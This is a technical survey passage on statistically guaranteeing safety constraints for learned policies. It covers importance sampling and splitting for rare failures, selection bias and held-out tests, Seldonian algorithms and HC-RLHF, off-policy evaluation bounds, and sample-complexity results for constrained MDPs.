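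Now suppose the car also crashes on 0.02% of dry trips, which raises the true rate to 0.07%. About 90% of such tests contain no dry crash, and their estimates are typically 0.05%. A single dry crash has a weight of 1.98 and raises the estimate to about 0.25%. The estimates are still correct on average, but a typical one is too low. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their estimator has this weakness when the network underestimates some failures.

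Estimating a failure rate saves fewer episodes than finding a single failure, because an accurate estimate has to cover all the common kinds of failure, while a search needs to find only one. In the tests, estimating the rate to within a factor of three at 95% confidence took 750 episodes instead of 11,000 for driving, and 15,000 instead of 510,000 for the humanoid. This reduced the number of episodes by factors of 14 and 34, compared with 198 and 3,100 for the search.

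The best test distribution depends on how predictable the failures are. Uesato and colleagues show that the variance is lowest when $q(x)$ is proportional to $P(x)$ times the square root of the probability of failure in $x$. A scenario that fails 1% of the time should appear a tenth as often, relative to its normal frequency, as one that always fails. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026), which tests language models, uses the failure probability itself, not its square root. The two rules agree when each scenario either always fails or never does. The 2026 paper's method learns the test distribution by repeatedly shifting it toward the failures found so far. Uesato and colleagues argue that this approach would be too slow for their humanoid because it needs some failures to start with.

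*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) uses a score to steer a generative model that proposes scenarios. It proves that this raises the chance of sampling a failure exactly when failures receive higher scores than other outcomes. An inaccurate score can therefore make the search worse than random sampling.

He, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, applied importance sampling to a simulated four-legged robot on rough terrain. The original policy failed at an estimated rate of 0.036%, or once in about 2,800 ordinary episodes. Random testing would have produced around 43 failures in 120,000 episodes, but their test produced at least 681 because it used a learned risk score to select difficult terrain. Their improved policy had an estimated failure rate of 0.015%.

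They also tested a physical robot arm with 50 weighted trials per policy. Because the weights were very uneven, they calculated an effective sample size of only 12.4. They reported a 3.7% failure rate for the improved policy, with a 95% interval from 1.3% to 6.6%. The interval comes from resampling the observed trials, so it can't account for heavily weighted failures that didn't occur in those trials.

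Mixing in some scenarios from normal operation limits the weights. If these scenarios make up a tenth of the test, no weight can exceed 10. The bounds for bounded costs from the previous section then apply, with 10 in place of the largest episode cost. After $N$ episodes without a failure, the best such bound is about $30/N$, ten times the $3/N$ from an ordinary test.

Importance sampling samples some scenarios more often than an ordinary test would, so it must sample others less often. If the failures are in those other scenarios, it is less likely to reveal them than an ordinary test of the same length. It saves episodes only when the tester has good reason to believe that the favored scenarios are the dangerous ones.

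### Splitting

Splitting reaches a rare failure through a series of less rare steps. The tester chooses a score that rises as a run gets closer to failure, such as how far a robot is leaning, and sets several levels. The simulator starts many runs, saves the state of each run that reaches the first level, and starts new runs from those states. Repeating this at each level gives the failure probability as a product:

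$$p=\mathbb{P}(\text{level }1)\times\mathbb{P}(\text{level }2\mid\text{level }1)\times\cdots\times\mathbb{P}(\text{failure}\mid\text{last level}).$$

Suppose a fall has a probability of one in a million, and each of six stages has a probability of 0.1. If the runs are roughly independent, 1,000 runs per stage give an estimate with a typical error of about 23%. Random testing needs about 18.5 million episodes for the same precision.

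The savings depend on the score and the levels. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the choice of levels strongly affects efficiency. *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2025), which applies the method to financial derivatives, describes a version that chooses the levels during the simulation, but the user still has to supply the score. A common automatic score counts the transitions between a state and the failure. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) points out that this score doesn't help when failure depends on unlikely timing, and derives one that includes the values of the system's timers.

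A score can also miss an entire kind of failure. If a robot usually falls after leaning too far but sometimes because a motor suddenly stops, levels based on leaning will produce many falls of the first kind and hardly any of the second. A yes-or-no failure signal provides no intermediate levels, which is why Uesato and colleagues ruled out this family of methods for their agents.

Splitting also needs a simulator that can restart from a saved state, with enough randomness after the restart for the copies to behave differently. It is impractical on a physical robot, which can't be returned to the exact state it was in halfway through a fall.

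## Testing on data that chose the policy or came from another policy

The bounds in the last two sections assume that someone fixed the policy before the test and then ran it to collect the test episodes. Training often breaks the first assumption, because an algorithm that picks a policy for its low measured cost tends to pick one whose measured cost was low by chance. The second fails when the new policy is too dangerous to run untested and engineers have only the old policy's episodes.

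### Why the chosen policy looks too safe

Suppose 100 candidate policies all have an expected cost of 30, above the limit of 25. An engineer runs each one for 30 episodes and picks the policy with the lowest sample mean. If the standard deviation between episodes is 40, each sample mean has a standard error of 7.3, and the lowest of the 100 is typically about 12. Adding the t margin of 12 gives an upper bound of 24, so the chosen policy passes. The test works as intended for any single policy, but the engineer has picked the one whose sample mean fell furthest below its expected cost.

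If each of 100 unsafe candidates has an independent 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one passes is $1-0.95^{100}$, or 99.4%. Training has the same problem on a larger scale, since every gradient step favors changes that happen to look safe on the current batch. Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017) point out in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that if an algorithm tests $K$ solutions, each with error probability $\alpha$, and may return any that passes, the probability that it returns an unsafe one can be as high as $\min(1,\alpha K)$.

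The simplest correction is to give each of the $K$ tests an error probability of $\alpha/K$. The chance that any of the $K$ bounds fails is then at most $\alpha$, even if all the tests use the same data. This is the union bound. With it, Hoeffding's margin becomes

$$b\,\sqrt{\frac{\ln(K/\alpha)}{2N}}.$$

For 100 candidates and $\alpha=0.05$, the margin is 1.6 times as large as for one candidate, and keeping it at its original size takes 2.5 times as many episodes. A million candidates raise the margin by a factor of only 2.4. But $K$ has to count every policy the search could have returned, not just the ones the engineer looked at. A network with 10,000 32-bit parameters can represent up to $2^{320{,}000}$ policies. Counting that many makes the margin about 270 times as large as for one candidate, so the union bound is useless.

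### Held-out data and its reuse

The alternative is to keep some data out of the search. The chosen policy then doesn't depend on the held-out data, so an ordinary bound applies with $K=1$, however many policies the search considered. Engineers can collect fresh episodes for the test when it is safe to run the policy. Otherwise, they can set aside part of a fixed dataset.

The protection weakens if a policy fails and the engineer trains another and tests it on the same held-out data. How much it weakens depends on what the engineer learns from each test. Suppose the engineer learns only whether each policy passed, and stops at the first pass. If the training data and search procedure are fixed, each attempt can test only one possible policy, because it happens only if all earlier policies failed. 20 attempts can therefore involve at most 20 policies. Dividing $\alpha$ by 20 covers them all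 and raises Hoeffding's margin by a factor of 1.4.

If the engineer also sees the measured cost, rounded to one of 100 values, each result can lead to 100 different next policies. Twenty attempts could then lead to about $10^{38}$ different policies, and covering them all raises the margin by a factor of 5.5. Collecting new test data for every attempt removes the need to cover all these possibilities. But if 20 unsafe policies each have a 5% chance of passing, there is still a 64% chance that at least one passes, so the engineer still has to divide $\alpha$ by 20.

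### Seldonian algorithms

In 2019, Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, made a safety test part of a general design for learning algorithms. They named it after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. A Seldonian algorithm $a$ must satisfy

$$\mathbb{P}\big(g(a(D))\le0\big)\ge1-\alpha,$$

where $D$ is the data, $a(D)$ is the solution that the algorithm returns, and $g$ measures undesirable behavior. For a cost limit, $g(\pi)=J_C(\pi)-d$. The probability is over the random data. Any particular policy is either safe or unsafe, so the requirement limits how often the algorithm returns an unsafe one.

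The usual design has four steps:

1. Split the data into two parts. The regression algorithm in the 2017 preprint uses 20% for the search and 80% for the test.
2. Use the first part to find a candidate that performs well and seems likely to pass the test.
3. Compute an upper confidence bound on $g$ for this one candidate from the second part.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is at most zero. Otherwise, return "no solution found".

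In step 2, the algorithm uses the search data and the size of the test set to predict the test's outcome. A general version in the preprint doubles the t margin in this prediction because candidates that barely seem safe during the search often fail the test.

The guarantee holds because the candidate depends only on the first part of the data, so the bound from the second part is valid with probability $1-\alpha$. The algorithm can return an unsafe candidate only when that bound is wrong. The quality of the search therefore affects how often the algorithm finds a solution, but not the guarantee.

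Under the guarantee, "no solution found" counts as a safe outcome, which makes sense if people can keep using an existing policy. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge that the design may not work where someone has to make a new decision.

Even when the guarantee holds, more than 5% of the *returned* policies can be unsafe. Suppose a poor search produces 95 slightly unsafe candidates and 5 safe ones in 100 runs. If the unsafe candidates pass 5% of the time and the safe ones 50% of the time, the algorithm returns about 4.8 unsafe policies and 2.5 safe ones. Fewer than 5 runs in 100 return an unsafe policy, so the guarantee holds, but about two thirds of the returned policies are unsafe.

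### What the Seldonian experiments tested

The preprint first uses simulated data about job applicants. The algorithm predicts aptitude from a résumé score, and the difference between two groups' average prediction errors must stay below 0.1. With Hoeffding's inequality, the algorithm needed about 500,000 data points before it returned a solution more often than not. With a t-test, it needed about 1,500. Thomas and colleagues call the second version quasi-Seldonian because the t-test relies on an approximation. Over 2,000 trials on these data, its error rate still stayed below the permitted 5%.

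They then predicted the university grades of 43,303 Brazilian students from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overrated men relative to women by 0.27 or 0.28 grade points. The quasi-Seldonian versions kept the difference to 0.03 or less, within the limit of 0.05, but had slightly larger prediction errors overall. This experiment hardly tests the 95% guarantee, because each training run left out a different student. The runs therefore shared almost all their data and amount to little more than one trial.

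Thomas and colleagues also applied the design to reinforcement learning, using a simulator of type 1 diabetes. A policy sets the insulin dose before each meal from the patient's blood sugar, the size of the meal and two numbers that a doctor tunes for the patient. The algorithm had to improve the treatment without increasing low blood sugar, which can be fatal. A standard algorithm often increased low blood sugar even though its reward function penalized it. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, which puts its failure probability below 1.5% at 95% confidence, well within the permitted 5%. It found safe improvements with one to five months of data. In the preprint, however, all the trials use the same simulated patient.

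The preprint's diabetes algorithm uses all the data both to choose a policy and to test it. It considers only 27 candidates, each of which draws the two numbers from a smaller range than the doctor's, and uses a union bound over the candidates and the original treatment. The union bound widens the margins, but with so few candidates this does less harm than giving up part of the data.

### A safety test for language models

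*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues, 2025) applies the Seldonian design to language models. People compare pairs of responses, once for helpfulness and once for harmfulness. One network learns a reward from the helpfulness comparisons, and another learns a cost from the harmfulness comparisons. The paper's method, HC-RLHF, trains the language model to earn reward while keeping the average cost plus a margin below a threshold. The margin is deliberately large, at four times the t margin for a training batch plus twice the t margin for the test set. The method then returns the model only if it passes a t-test on held-out prompts.

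This test avoids the problem of data from another policy because the held-out data are prompts, and the trained model writes its own responses to them.

The main check of the guarantee allowed the algorithm to return an unsafe model with probability at most 10%. In 30 trials with a small model, it never returned an unsafe one. If the trials were independent, this would put the failure rate below 9.5% at 95% confidence, just enough to support the guarantee. But the trials resampled the same dataset, so they were not fully independent. Every candidate also passed the test and was safe, so the experiment shows that the pessimistic training worked, but not that the test would have rejected an unsafe model.

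Another experiment compared HC-RLHF with Safe RLHF, an earlier method without the margin or the test, at five thresholds. HC-RLHF produced a safe model at all five, and Safe RLHF did so at the three least strict. Each threshold had only one trial. Chittepu and colleagues also used GPT-4 to compare the two methods' responses to 100 new prompts. GPT-4 rated HC-RLHF's response less harmful in 46 cases and more harmful in 29.

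The guarantee applies only to the cost network's scores, so it doesn't cover any harm that the network misses. An average cost below zero also has no fixed meaning in terms of harm, because the network's training loss depends only on the difference between two responses' costs. Adding 5 to every cost would leave the loss unchanged. Safe RLHF uses extra loss terms to raise the costs of harmful responses and lower those of harmless ones, but HC-RLHF omits these terms. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee also requires the sample mean to be normally distributed and users' prompts to come from the same distribution as the test prompts.

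### Reweighting the old policy's episodes

In the diabetes experiment, the data came from the doctor's settings, but the candidates used different ones. Off-policy evaluation can correct for this difference with the importance sampling described in the previous section. The weights then account for a change of policy instead of a change of scenarios.

Let $\pi$ be the old policy and $\pi'$ the new one. If $\mu$ is the distribution of starting states and $P$ gives the transition probabilities, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ under $\pi$ is

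$$p_\pi(\tau)=\mu(s_0)\prod_t\pi(a_t|s_t)\,P(s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t).$$

Dividing $p_{\pi'}(\tau)$ by $p_\pi(\tau)$ cancels the unknown $\mu$ and $P$, which leaves the weight

$$w(\tau)=\prod_t\frac{\pi'(a_t|s_t)}{\pi(a_t|s_t)}.$$

If $X$ is the total cost of the trajectory, then

$$\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}[w(\tau)X]=\sum_\tau p_\pi(\tau)\frac{p_{\pi'}(\tau)}{p_\pi(\tau)}X(\tau)=J_C(\pi').$$

The average of $w_iX_i$ over the recorded episodes is therefore an unbiased estimate of the new policy's cost. The engineer must know how likely the old policy was to choose each recorded action, and the old policy must have a nonzero probability of taking any action that the new one might take.

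CPO's surrogate avoids the long product by correcting only one action at a time, which keeps the variance low but leaves the policy-change error.

Jiang and Li warn that the estimate is unbiased only if the new policy doesn't depend on the data used to evaluate it. Suppose an optimizer minimizing the weighted cost estimate finds a policy that makes every recorded action 10% less likely. Over 100 steps, each weight falls to $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.00003. The estimated cost is then almost zero, although the policy has only made the recorded actions less likely. Testing on a separate set of episodes would remove this bias.

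### How quickly the weights grow

If the new policy can make an action 1.1 times as likely at every step, the largest weight over 100 steps is $1.1^{100}$, or about 13,800. For episode costs between 0 and 100 and a margin of 5, the Hoeffding bound from the previous sections needed 600 direct episodes, but with the weights it needs about 110 billion. The empirical Bernstein bound needs between about 2.4 million and 45 million, depending on how much the weighted costs vary.

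Most weights are nowhere near the maximum. For example, suppose a car brakes at each step with probability 0.50 under the old policy and 0.55 under the new one, and otherwise coasts. The ratio at each step is then 1.1 or 0.9, with equal probability. Over 100 steps, the average squared weight is $1.01^{100}$, or 2.7, so roughly 2.7 weighted episodes are as informative as one direct episode. Over 1,000 steps, the average squared weight is about 21,000. This policy change has a KL divergence of 0.005, half the usual trust-region limit, but it makes 1,000-step episodes almost useless for a weighted test.

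As in the earlier test on icy roads, a typical estimate is too low. Over 1,000 steps, the median weight for the braking car is about 0.007, although the average is 1. If the estimate were of reward, the same error would make a policy look worse than it is.

SPoRt, a method for certifying policies, uses the same kind of product but limits the ratio at each step in advance.

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh introduced high-confidence off-policy evaluation in 2015 to put bounds on such estimates. *Diverse Exploration for Fast and Safe Policy Improvement* (Cohen, Yu and Wright, 2018) describes the method as scaling each episode's total reward to between 0 and 1, multiplying it by the weight, and computing a lower confidence bound on the average. To bound the cost $X$ instead, an engineer can apply the method to $b-X$, where $b$ is the largest possible cost. Subtracting the lower bound on the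 average of $b-X$ from $b$ gives an upper bound on the average cost.

In *Bootstrapping with Models*, Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2017) describe the inequality behind the method as the state of the art for exact bounds, but say it needs too much data to be used where data are scarce, as in robotics. They report that bootstrapping the weighted episodes needs about a tenth as much data but gives no exact guarantee.

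The diabetes algorithm in Thomas and colleagues' preprint avoids the long product by computing one weight per day, based only on the pair of settings used for that day's treatment. The pair is drawn from the doctor's range. A candidate's range is a quarter of that size, so the weight is 4 if the pair falls inside the candidate's range and 0 otherwise, no matter how many meals the day contains.

A safety test based on weights is more likely to pass a policy similar to the old one than an equally safe policy that acts differently, because the similar policy's estimate has lower variance. Cohen and colleagues point out that this can hold back improvement. They propose running several different policies that have already passed and pooling the data. In their theory, dividing the episodes equally between these policies is the best choice in the worst case, when nobody knows which candidates will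 be tested next.

### Estimators with less variance

A cost at step $t$ can't depend on later actions, so its weight can leave out the later ratios. This per-step version reduces the variance without adding bias. But Jiang and Li note that the variance still easily grows exponentially with episode length.

Another approach divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of episodes:

$$\frac{\sum_i w_iX_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

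The estimate always lies within the range of the observed costs, and making all the actions less likely no longer pushes it toward zero. However, it is biased. With one episode, the weight cancels and the estimate is the old policy's cost in that episode. Hanna and colleagues explain that the estimate moves from the old policy's value toward the new policy's as the data grow. If a safe policy gathered the data and a dangerous one is under test, a small sample makes the dangerous policy look safer than it is.

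Kuzborskij, Vernade and colleagues (2021), in *Confident Off-Policy Evaluation and Selection through Self-Normalized Importance Weighting*, prove a finite-sample bound that accounts for this bias, but only for problems with a single decision and a particular kind of reward. They use it to choose the policy with the highest lower bound on reward rather than the highest estimate, which avoids policies that look good only because their estimates are noisy. For cost, the same approach would choose the policy with the lowest upper bound. The chosen policy's bound must still be corrected for the number of candidates to count as a guarantee.

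Jiang and Li's doubly robust estimator uses a critic to reduce the variance. Let $\hat Q$ be the critic's cost prediction for a state and action, $\hat V$ its average over the new policy's actions, and $r_t$ the probability ratio at step $t$. Working backward from the end of the episode, the estimate is

$$D_t=\hat V(s_t)+r_t\big(c_t+\gamma D_{t+1}-\hat Q(s_t,a_t)\big).$$

Averaged over the old policy's actions, $r_t\hat Q(s_t,a_t)$ equals $\hat V(s_t)$, so the critic's errors cancel on average and the estimate stays unbiased, provided the critic was not trained on the episodes used in the estimate. If the critic predicts a cost of 10 and the observed cost is 12, the ratio $r_t$ multiplies only the difference of 2.

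An accurate critic removes most of the variance due to the old policy's choice of actions. But even a perfect critic can leave a large variance, because it can't predict random events in the environment and the importance ratios multiply the resulting prediction errors.

### Bootstrap and kernel bounds

The bootstrap computes the estimate for many resampled datasets. For a 95% upper bound on cost, the engineer takes the value that 95% of these estimates fall below. Hanna and colleagues call such bounds "semi-safe" because they have no finite-sample guarantee.

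Two bootstrap methods needed far less data in tests than earlier methods based on importance weights. The first learns a model of the environment from each resampled dataset and simulates the new policy in it. It can converge to the wrong answer if no model in the chosen class matches the environment. The second combines the bootstrap with a self-normalized version of the doubly robust estimator. It doesn't have this problem, because its weights correct the model's errors as the data grow.

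Hanna and colleagues also bound the error of the learned model. For an episode of $L$ steps with rewards up to $r_{\max}$, the error is at most

$$2Lr_{\max}\sqrt{2\,D},$$

where $D$ is the KL divergence between real and simulated trajectories under the new policy. The largest possible total is $Lr_{\max}$, so the bound is vacuous once $D$ reaches 1/8. Over 100 steps, that allows an average divergence of only 0.00125 per step. They say that the bound is too loose to use as a margin in practice, and treat it as a guide to when the model is likely to be biased.

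Feng, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics*, avoid weights altogether, so they don't need to know the old policy. Their method relies on the fact that the true function $Q_C^{\pi'}$ satisfies

$$Q(s,a)=\mathbb{E}\big[c+\gamma Q(s',a')\big],$$

where $a'$ is the new policy's action in the next state $s'$. For each candidate function $Q$, a loss measures how badly the recorded transitions violate this equation. It multiplies the violations at pairs of transitions and gives more weight to similar pairs, as measured by a kernel. The upper bound on cost is the highest expected cost of any function in a chosen class whose loss is below a threshold.

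The bound has a finite-sample guarantee if the class contains the true function, but the data can't confirm that it does. A larger class is more likely to contain the true function but gives a wider bound.

In the running example, the upper bound depends mostly on the function class. With $\gamma=0.99$, costs between 0 and 1 and kernel values of at most 1, the paper's basic inequality sets the threshold at about 154 for a million transitions. Suppose that every recorded cost is zero. A function that predicts a discounted total cost of 100 everywhere then violates the equation by only 1 at each transition, because $0.99\times100$ is 99. Its loss is at most 1, which is below the threshold, so the data don't rule it out. Unless the class excludes this function, the upper bound is 100, the largest possible discounted total cost.

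| Method | Finite-sample guarantee? | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted or doubly robust estimate with Hoeffding's inequality | Yes | Known action probabilities, limited weights, and a policy and critic chosen without the test data |
| Bound of Kuzborskij and colleagues | Yes | One decision per episode, known action probabilities, restricted rewards |
| Kernel bound of Feng and colleagues | Yes | True cost function in the chosen class |
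| Weighted estimate with a t-test or bootstrap | No | Sample large and representative enough |
| Model-based bootstrap | No | Representative sample and an accurate model |

### Why the mean is not enough

The average of the weighted costs $w_iX_i$ is an unbiased estimate of the mean cost, but their sample variance can be a biased estimate of the variance of the cost. Suppose every episode has a cost of exactly 25 under both policies, so the true variance is zero. The weighted costs still vary because the weights do. In the example of the car over 100 steps, their standard deviation is about 33. *High-Confidence Off-Policy (or Counterfactual) Variance Estimation* (Chandak, Shankar and Thomas, 2021) shows that the sample variance of the weighted costs can stay wrong however many episodes there are.

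They use the formula

$$\mathrm{Var}_{\pi'}(X)=\mathbb{E}_\pi[wX^2]-\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[wX]\big)^2.$$

The first term is an ordinary weighted average. Squaring an estimated mean would bias the second term, so the method splits the episodes into two halves, estimates the mean from each half and multiplies the two estimates. The product is unbiased because the halves are independent. The estimated variance can be negative in a small sample.

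A small error in the estimated mean can cause a large error in the estimated variance. If the true mean cost is 25 and the standard deviation is 5, the average squared cost is 650 and the variance is $650-625=25$. Overestimating the mean by 1% lowers the variance estimate to 12.4, about half its true value.

Chandak and colleagues also construct intervals with guaranteed coverage. They get the upper limit for the variance by combining an upper bound on $\mathbb{E}[wX^2]$ with a lower bound on the squared mean, splitting the permitted error probability between the two. Squaring the cost widens the range, so these intervals need even more data than those for the mean. They also offer bootstrap intervals, which are more practical but approximate.

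Rare failures are even harder to test for. Policies A and B from the first section both have an expected cost of 25, so even a perfect estimate of the mean can't show that only policy B has episodes that cost 1,000. The engineer can estimate the failure probability directly by averaging $w_iF_i$, where $F_i$ is 1 if episode $i$ fails and 0 otherwise. But if the old policy rarely fails, its data may contain no failures, and the estimate is then zero for every new policy, even one that fails often. If weights can reach 13,800, ruling out failure rates above 1% takes about 4.1 million failure-free episodes of the old policy, compared with 299 of the new one.

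## How many samples a learner needs to guarantee a constraint

The tests in the last three sections evaluate a policy that already exists. Sample complexity bounds cover the whole learning process. They bound how much data an algorithm needs before the policy it returns is almost certain to be both safe and close to the best safe policy. Most of them assume a CMDP with finite numbers of states $S$ and actions $A$, and they hold for every such CMDP.

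### Relaxed and strict feasibility

Suppose that episodes last $H$ steps and that reward and cost lie between 0 and 1 at each step, so neither total exceeds $H$. Let $\pi^*$ be the best policy with an expected cost of at most $d$. Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári (2022), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two goals. Under relaxed feasibility, the learner has to return a policy $\hat\pi$ with

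$$J_R(\hat\pi)\ge J_R(\pi^*)-\varepsilon,\qquad J_C(\hat\pi)\le d+\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a chosen accuracy. Under strict feasibility, the reward condition is the same, but the cost must satisfy $J_C(\hat\pi)\le d$.

The difficulty of the strict version depends on the Slater constant $\zeta$. Each policy corresponds to a point on a chart, with expected cost on the horizontal axis and expected reward on the vertical axis. An agent can choose between two policies by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode, which gives any point on the line segment between them, so the points fill a convex region. The cost limit is a vertical line through this region, and the agent may only use policies on the line or to its left.

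The Slater constant $\zeta$ is the distance from the line to the leftmost point of the region, which represents the safest policy. If $\zeta$ is large, moving the line a little to the left reduces the reward only slightly. If $\zeta$ is small, the allowed part of the region is narrow, and its upper edge can be so steep that the same move removes most of the reward.

### Tightening the limit, with a proof

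*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (Liu, Li and Yang, 2026) studies a learner that can only gather data by running episodes. The algorithm estimates transition probabilities by counting how often each action led from one state to another. Where data are scarce, it raises the estimated reward and lowers the estimated cost, which encourages the agent to try unfamiliar actions. It uses a stricter cost limit to offset the risk of underestimating the cost.

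Let $\hat J_R$ and $\hat J_C$ be the estimated reward and cost. With high probability, the estimates are too optimistic by at most some error $u$ for the policies that matter in the proof:

$$\hat J_C(\pi)\le J_C(\pi)\le\hat J_C(\pi)+u,\qquad J_R(\pi)\le\hat J_R(\pi)\le J_R(\pi)+u.$$

The algorithm looks for the policy with the highest $\hat J_R$ among those with $\hat J_C\le d-\Delta$. Setting the margin $\Delta$ equal to $u$ makes the result safe, because

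$$J_C(\hat\pi)\le\hat J_C(\hat\pi)+u\le d-\Delta+u=d.$$

The stricter limit might also have ruled out every good policy. To show that it hasn't, let $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ be the safest policy, with a cost of $d-\zeta$. At the start of each episode, choose $\pi_{\text{safe}}$ with probability $\Delta/\zeta$ and $\pi^*$ otherwise. The expected cost of this mixture is at most

$$\Big(1-\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}\Big)d+\frac{\Delta}{\zeta}(d-\zeta)=d-\Delta,$$

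so the mixture meets the stricter limit. It gives up a reward of at most $H$ in a fraction $\Delta/\zeta$ of episodes, so it loses at most $\Delta H/\zeta$ on average. Since $\hat\pi$ has at least as high an estimated reward as the mixture,

$$J_R(\hat\pi)\ge J_R(\pi^*)-\frac{\Delta H}{\zeta}-u.$$

With $\Delta=u=\zeta\varepsilon/(2H)$, each of the two losses is at most $\varepsilon/2$, which completes the argument. The full proof also allows for a small error in solving the estimated problem.

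The hardest part is bounding the estimation error for a policy that the algorithm chose using the same data. One option is to estimate every transition probability accurately enough for all policies at once, but the number of samples then grows with $S^2$ instead of $S$. Vaswani and colleagues avoid this by considering fewer policies. Their algorithm tries a series of Lagrange multipliers and, for each one, finds the best policy for the combined reward and cost. It rounds the multipliers to a grid, so there are finitely many such problems and a union bound can cover them all. With $\gamma=0.99$, $\varepsilon=5$ and $\zeta=10$, the grid has around three million values, ignoring constants, but the bound depends on that number only through its logarithm, which is about 15.

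Even for a fixed multiplier, the best policy depends on the data. Vaswani and colleagues add a little random noise to the rewards so that the best action in each state is clearly better than the rest. For each state and action, they then show that the policy belongs to a small set that doesn't depend on the samples for that pair, so standard inequalities apply to those samples.

### The cost of allowing no violation

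Vaswani and colleagues assume a simulator that can start from any state and action and return a random next state. For discounted costs, their algorithm needs about

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{(strict)}$$

sampled transitions, leaving out constants and logarithms. The relaxed bound matches the known minimum for problems without any constraint. Liu and colleagues obtain corresponding results for online learning, where the learner needs about

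$$\frac{SAH^3}{\varepsilon^2}\quad\text{(relaxed)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad\frac{SAH^5}{\varepsilon^2\zeta^2}\quad\text{(strict)}$$

episodes. With 1,000 states, 10 actions, a horizon of 100, $\varepsilon=5$ and $\zeta=10$, that is $4\times10^8$ episodes for the relaxed version and $4\times10^{10}$ for the strict one. At a million simulated steps per second, these would take 11 hours and 46 days.

For online learning, the strict bound is larger than the relaxed bound by a factor of $H^2/\zeta^2$, which is 100 here. In the proof, the estimation error after $K$ episodes is about $\sqrt{SAH^3/K}$, so the number of episodes required grows with the inverse square of the error allowed. The relaxed version allows an error of about $\varepsilon$. The strict version requires an error smaller by a factor of about $H/\zeta$, because any margin can reduce reward by up to $H/\zeta$ times its size. In the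 example, the margin $\Delta$ is 0.25.

Most of the extra data therefore goes toward improving reward. A designer with enough episodes for the relaxed guarantee could run the same algorithm with the limit lowered by 5. The returned policy would then meet the original limit, but it might earn up to 55 less than the best safe policy, out of a possible 100. The additional episodes are needed to reduce that maximum loss to 5.

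These counts also leave out large constants. Liu and colleagues adjust rewards and costs using several terms. For 95% confidence in the example, one of these terms is about 400,000 divided by the number of times the agent has taken a given action in a given state at a given step. The term stays above 1, the largest possible reward for a step, until that number reaches about 400,000. Reaching it for every combination of state, action and step would take at least $4\times10^9$ episodes, ten times the relaxed figure.

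Even with a positive margin, individual training episodes can be unsafe. The algorithm returns a random mixture of all the policies it used, and the theorem limits the mixture's expected cost. Early policies can exceed the limit if later ones stay far enough below it. The theorem doesn't guarantee that the last policy, or any other single policy, meets the limit on its own.

### Why a nearly infeasible problem needs more data

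Vaswani and colleagues explain the role of $\zeta$ with a choice between two actions. The first earns a reward of 100 and exceeds the cost limit by $\zeta$. The second earns nothing and stays below the limit by $\zeta$. The best policy chooses each action half the time and earns 50 on average.

Suppose the learner overestimates the cost of the safe action by 1 and knows everything else exactly. To stay within the limit according to its estimates, it has to choose the safe action more often than necessary:

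| Slater constant $\zeta$ | Probability of the safe action | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.53 | 47 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 33 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |

A learner that overestimates the cost by the same amount in two problems loses 3 units of reward in one and all 50 in the other. If it underestimated the cost, it would break the limit.

A lower bound in the same paper shows that no algorithm can avoid this in general. The proof uses $SA+1$ CMDPs with the same layout, in which at most one state-action pair has a slightly different chance of staying in place. A learner that doesn't notice the difference either breaks the limit or loses too much reward. To succeed on all of these CMDPs, any learner needs a number of samples that matches the strict upper bound up to logarithmic factors. This is a worst-case result, so a particular problem may need far fewer samples.

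Liu and colleagues extend the lower bound to online learning by arguing that a simulator can generate ordinary episodes. Since each episode contains $H$ transitions, applying this argument directly seems to give a lower bound of $SAH^4/(\varepsilon^2\zeta^2)$ episodes, a factor of $H$ below their upper bound. The missing factor may come from their more general setting, where the transition probabilities can change at every step of an episode, but they don't prove that.

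The learner also has to know $\zeta$ to choose the margin. With a simulator, Vaswani and colleagues can estimate $\zeta$ to within a factor of 2 using about $SA/((1-\gamma)^3\zeta^2)$ more samples. Liu and colleagues' online algorithm takes $\zeta$ as an input.

### Average costs, linear structure and several constraints

Three papers from 2025 extend the simulator results. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Average-Reward MDPs* (Wei, Li and Yang, 2025) limits the long-run average cost per step. Two quantities replace the horizon: the longest average time $B$ that a policy takes to settle into the states it will keep revisiting, and the bias span $h$, which measures how much the starting state can affect total reward or cost. The learner has to know upper bounds on both, and the proof assumes a condition on the variance of every policy's discounted value.

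Their returned policy is also a mixture, but the random draw matters more here because the agent draws one policy at the start and follows it forever. If half of the draws have an average cost of 0.5 and the rest 0.1, the mixture meets a limit of 0.3, but half of all deployed agents exceed it permanently.

*Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) allows infinitely many states. It assumes that transition probabilities, rewards and costs are all linear in $k$ known features of the state and action. Its sample bound scales with $k^2$ instead of the number of state-action pairs, $SA$, but has an extra factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$ with 100 features, this bound is smaller only if there are more than a million state-action pairs.

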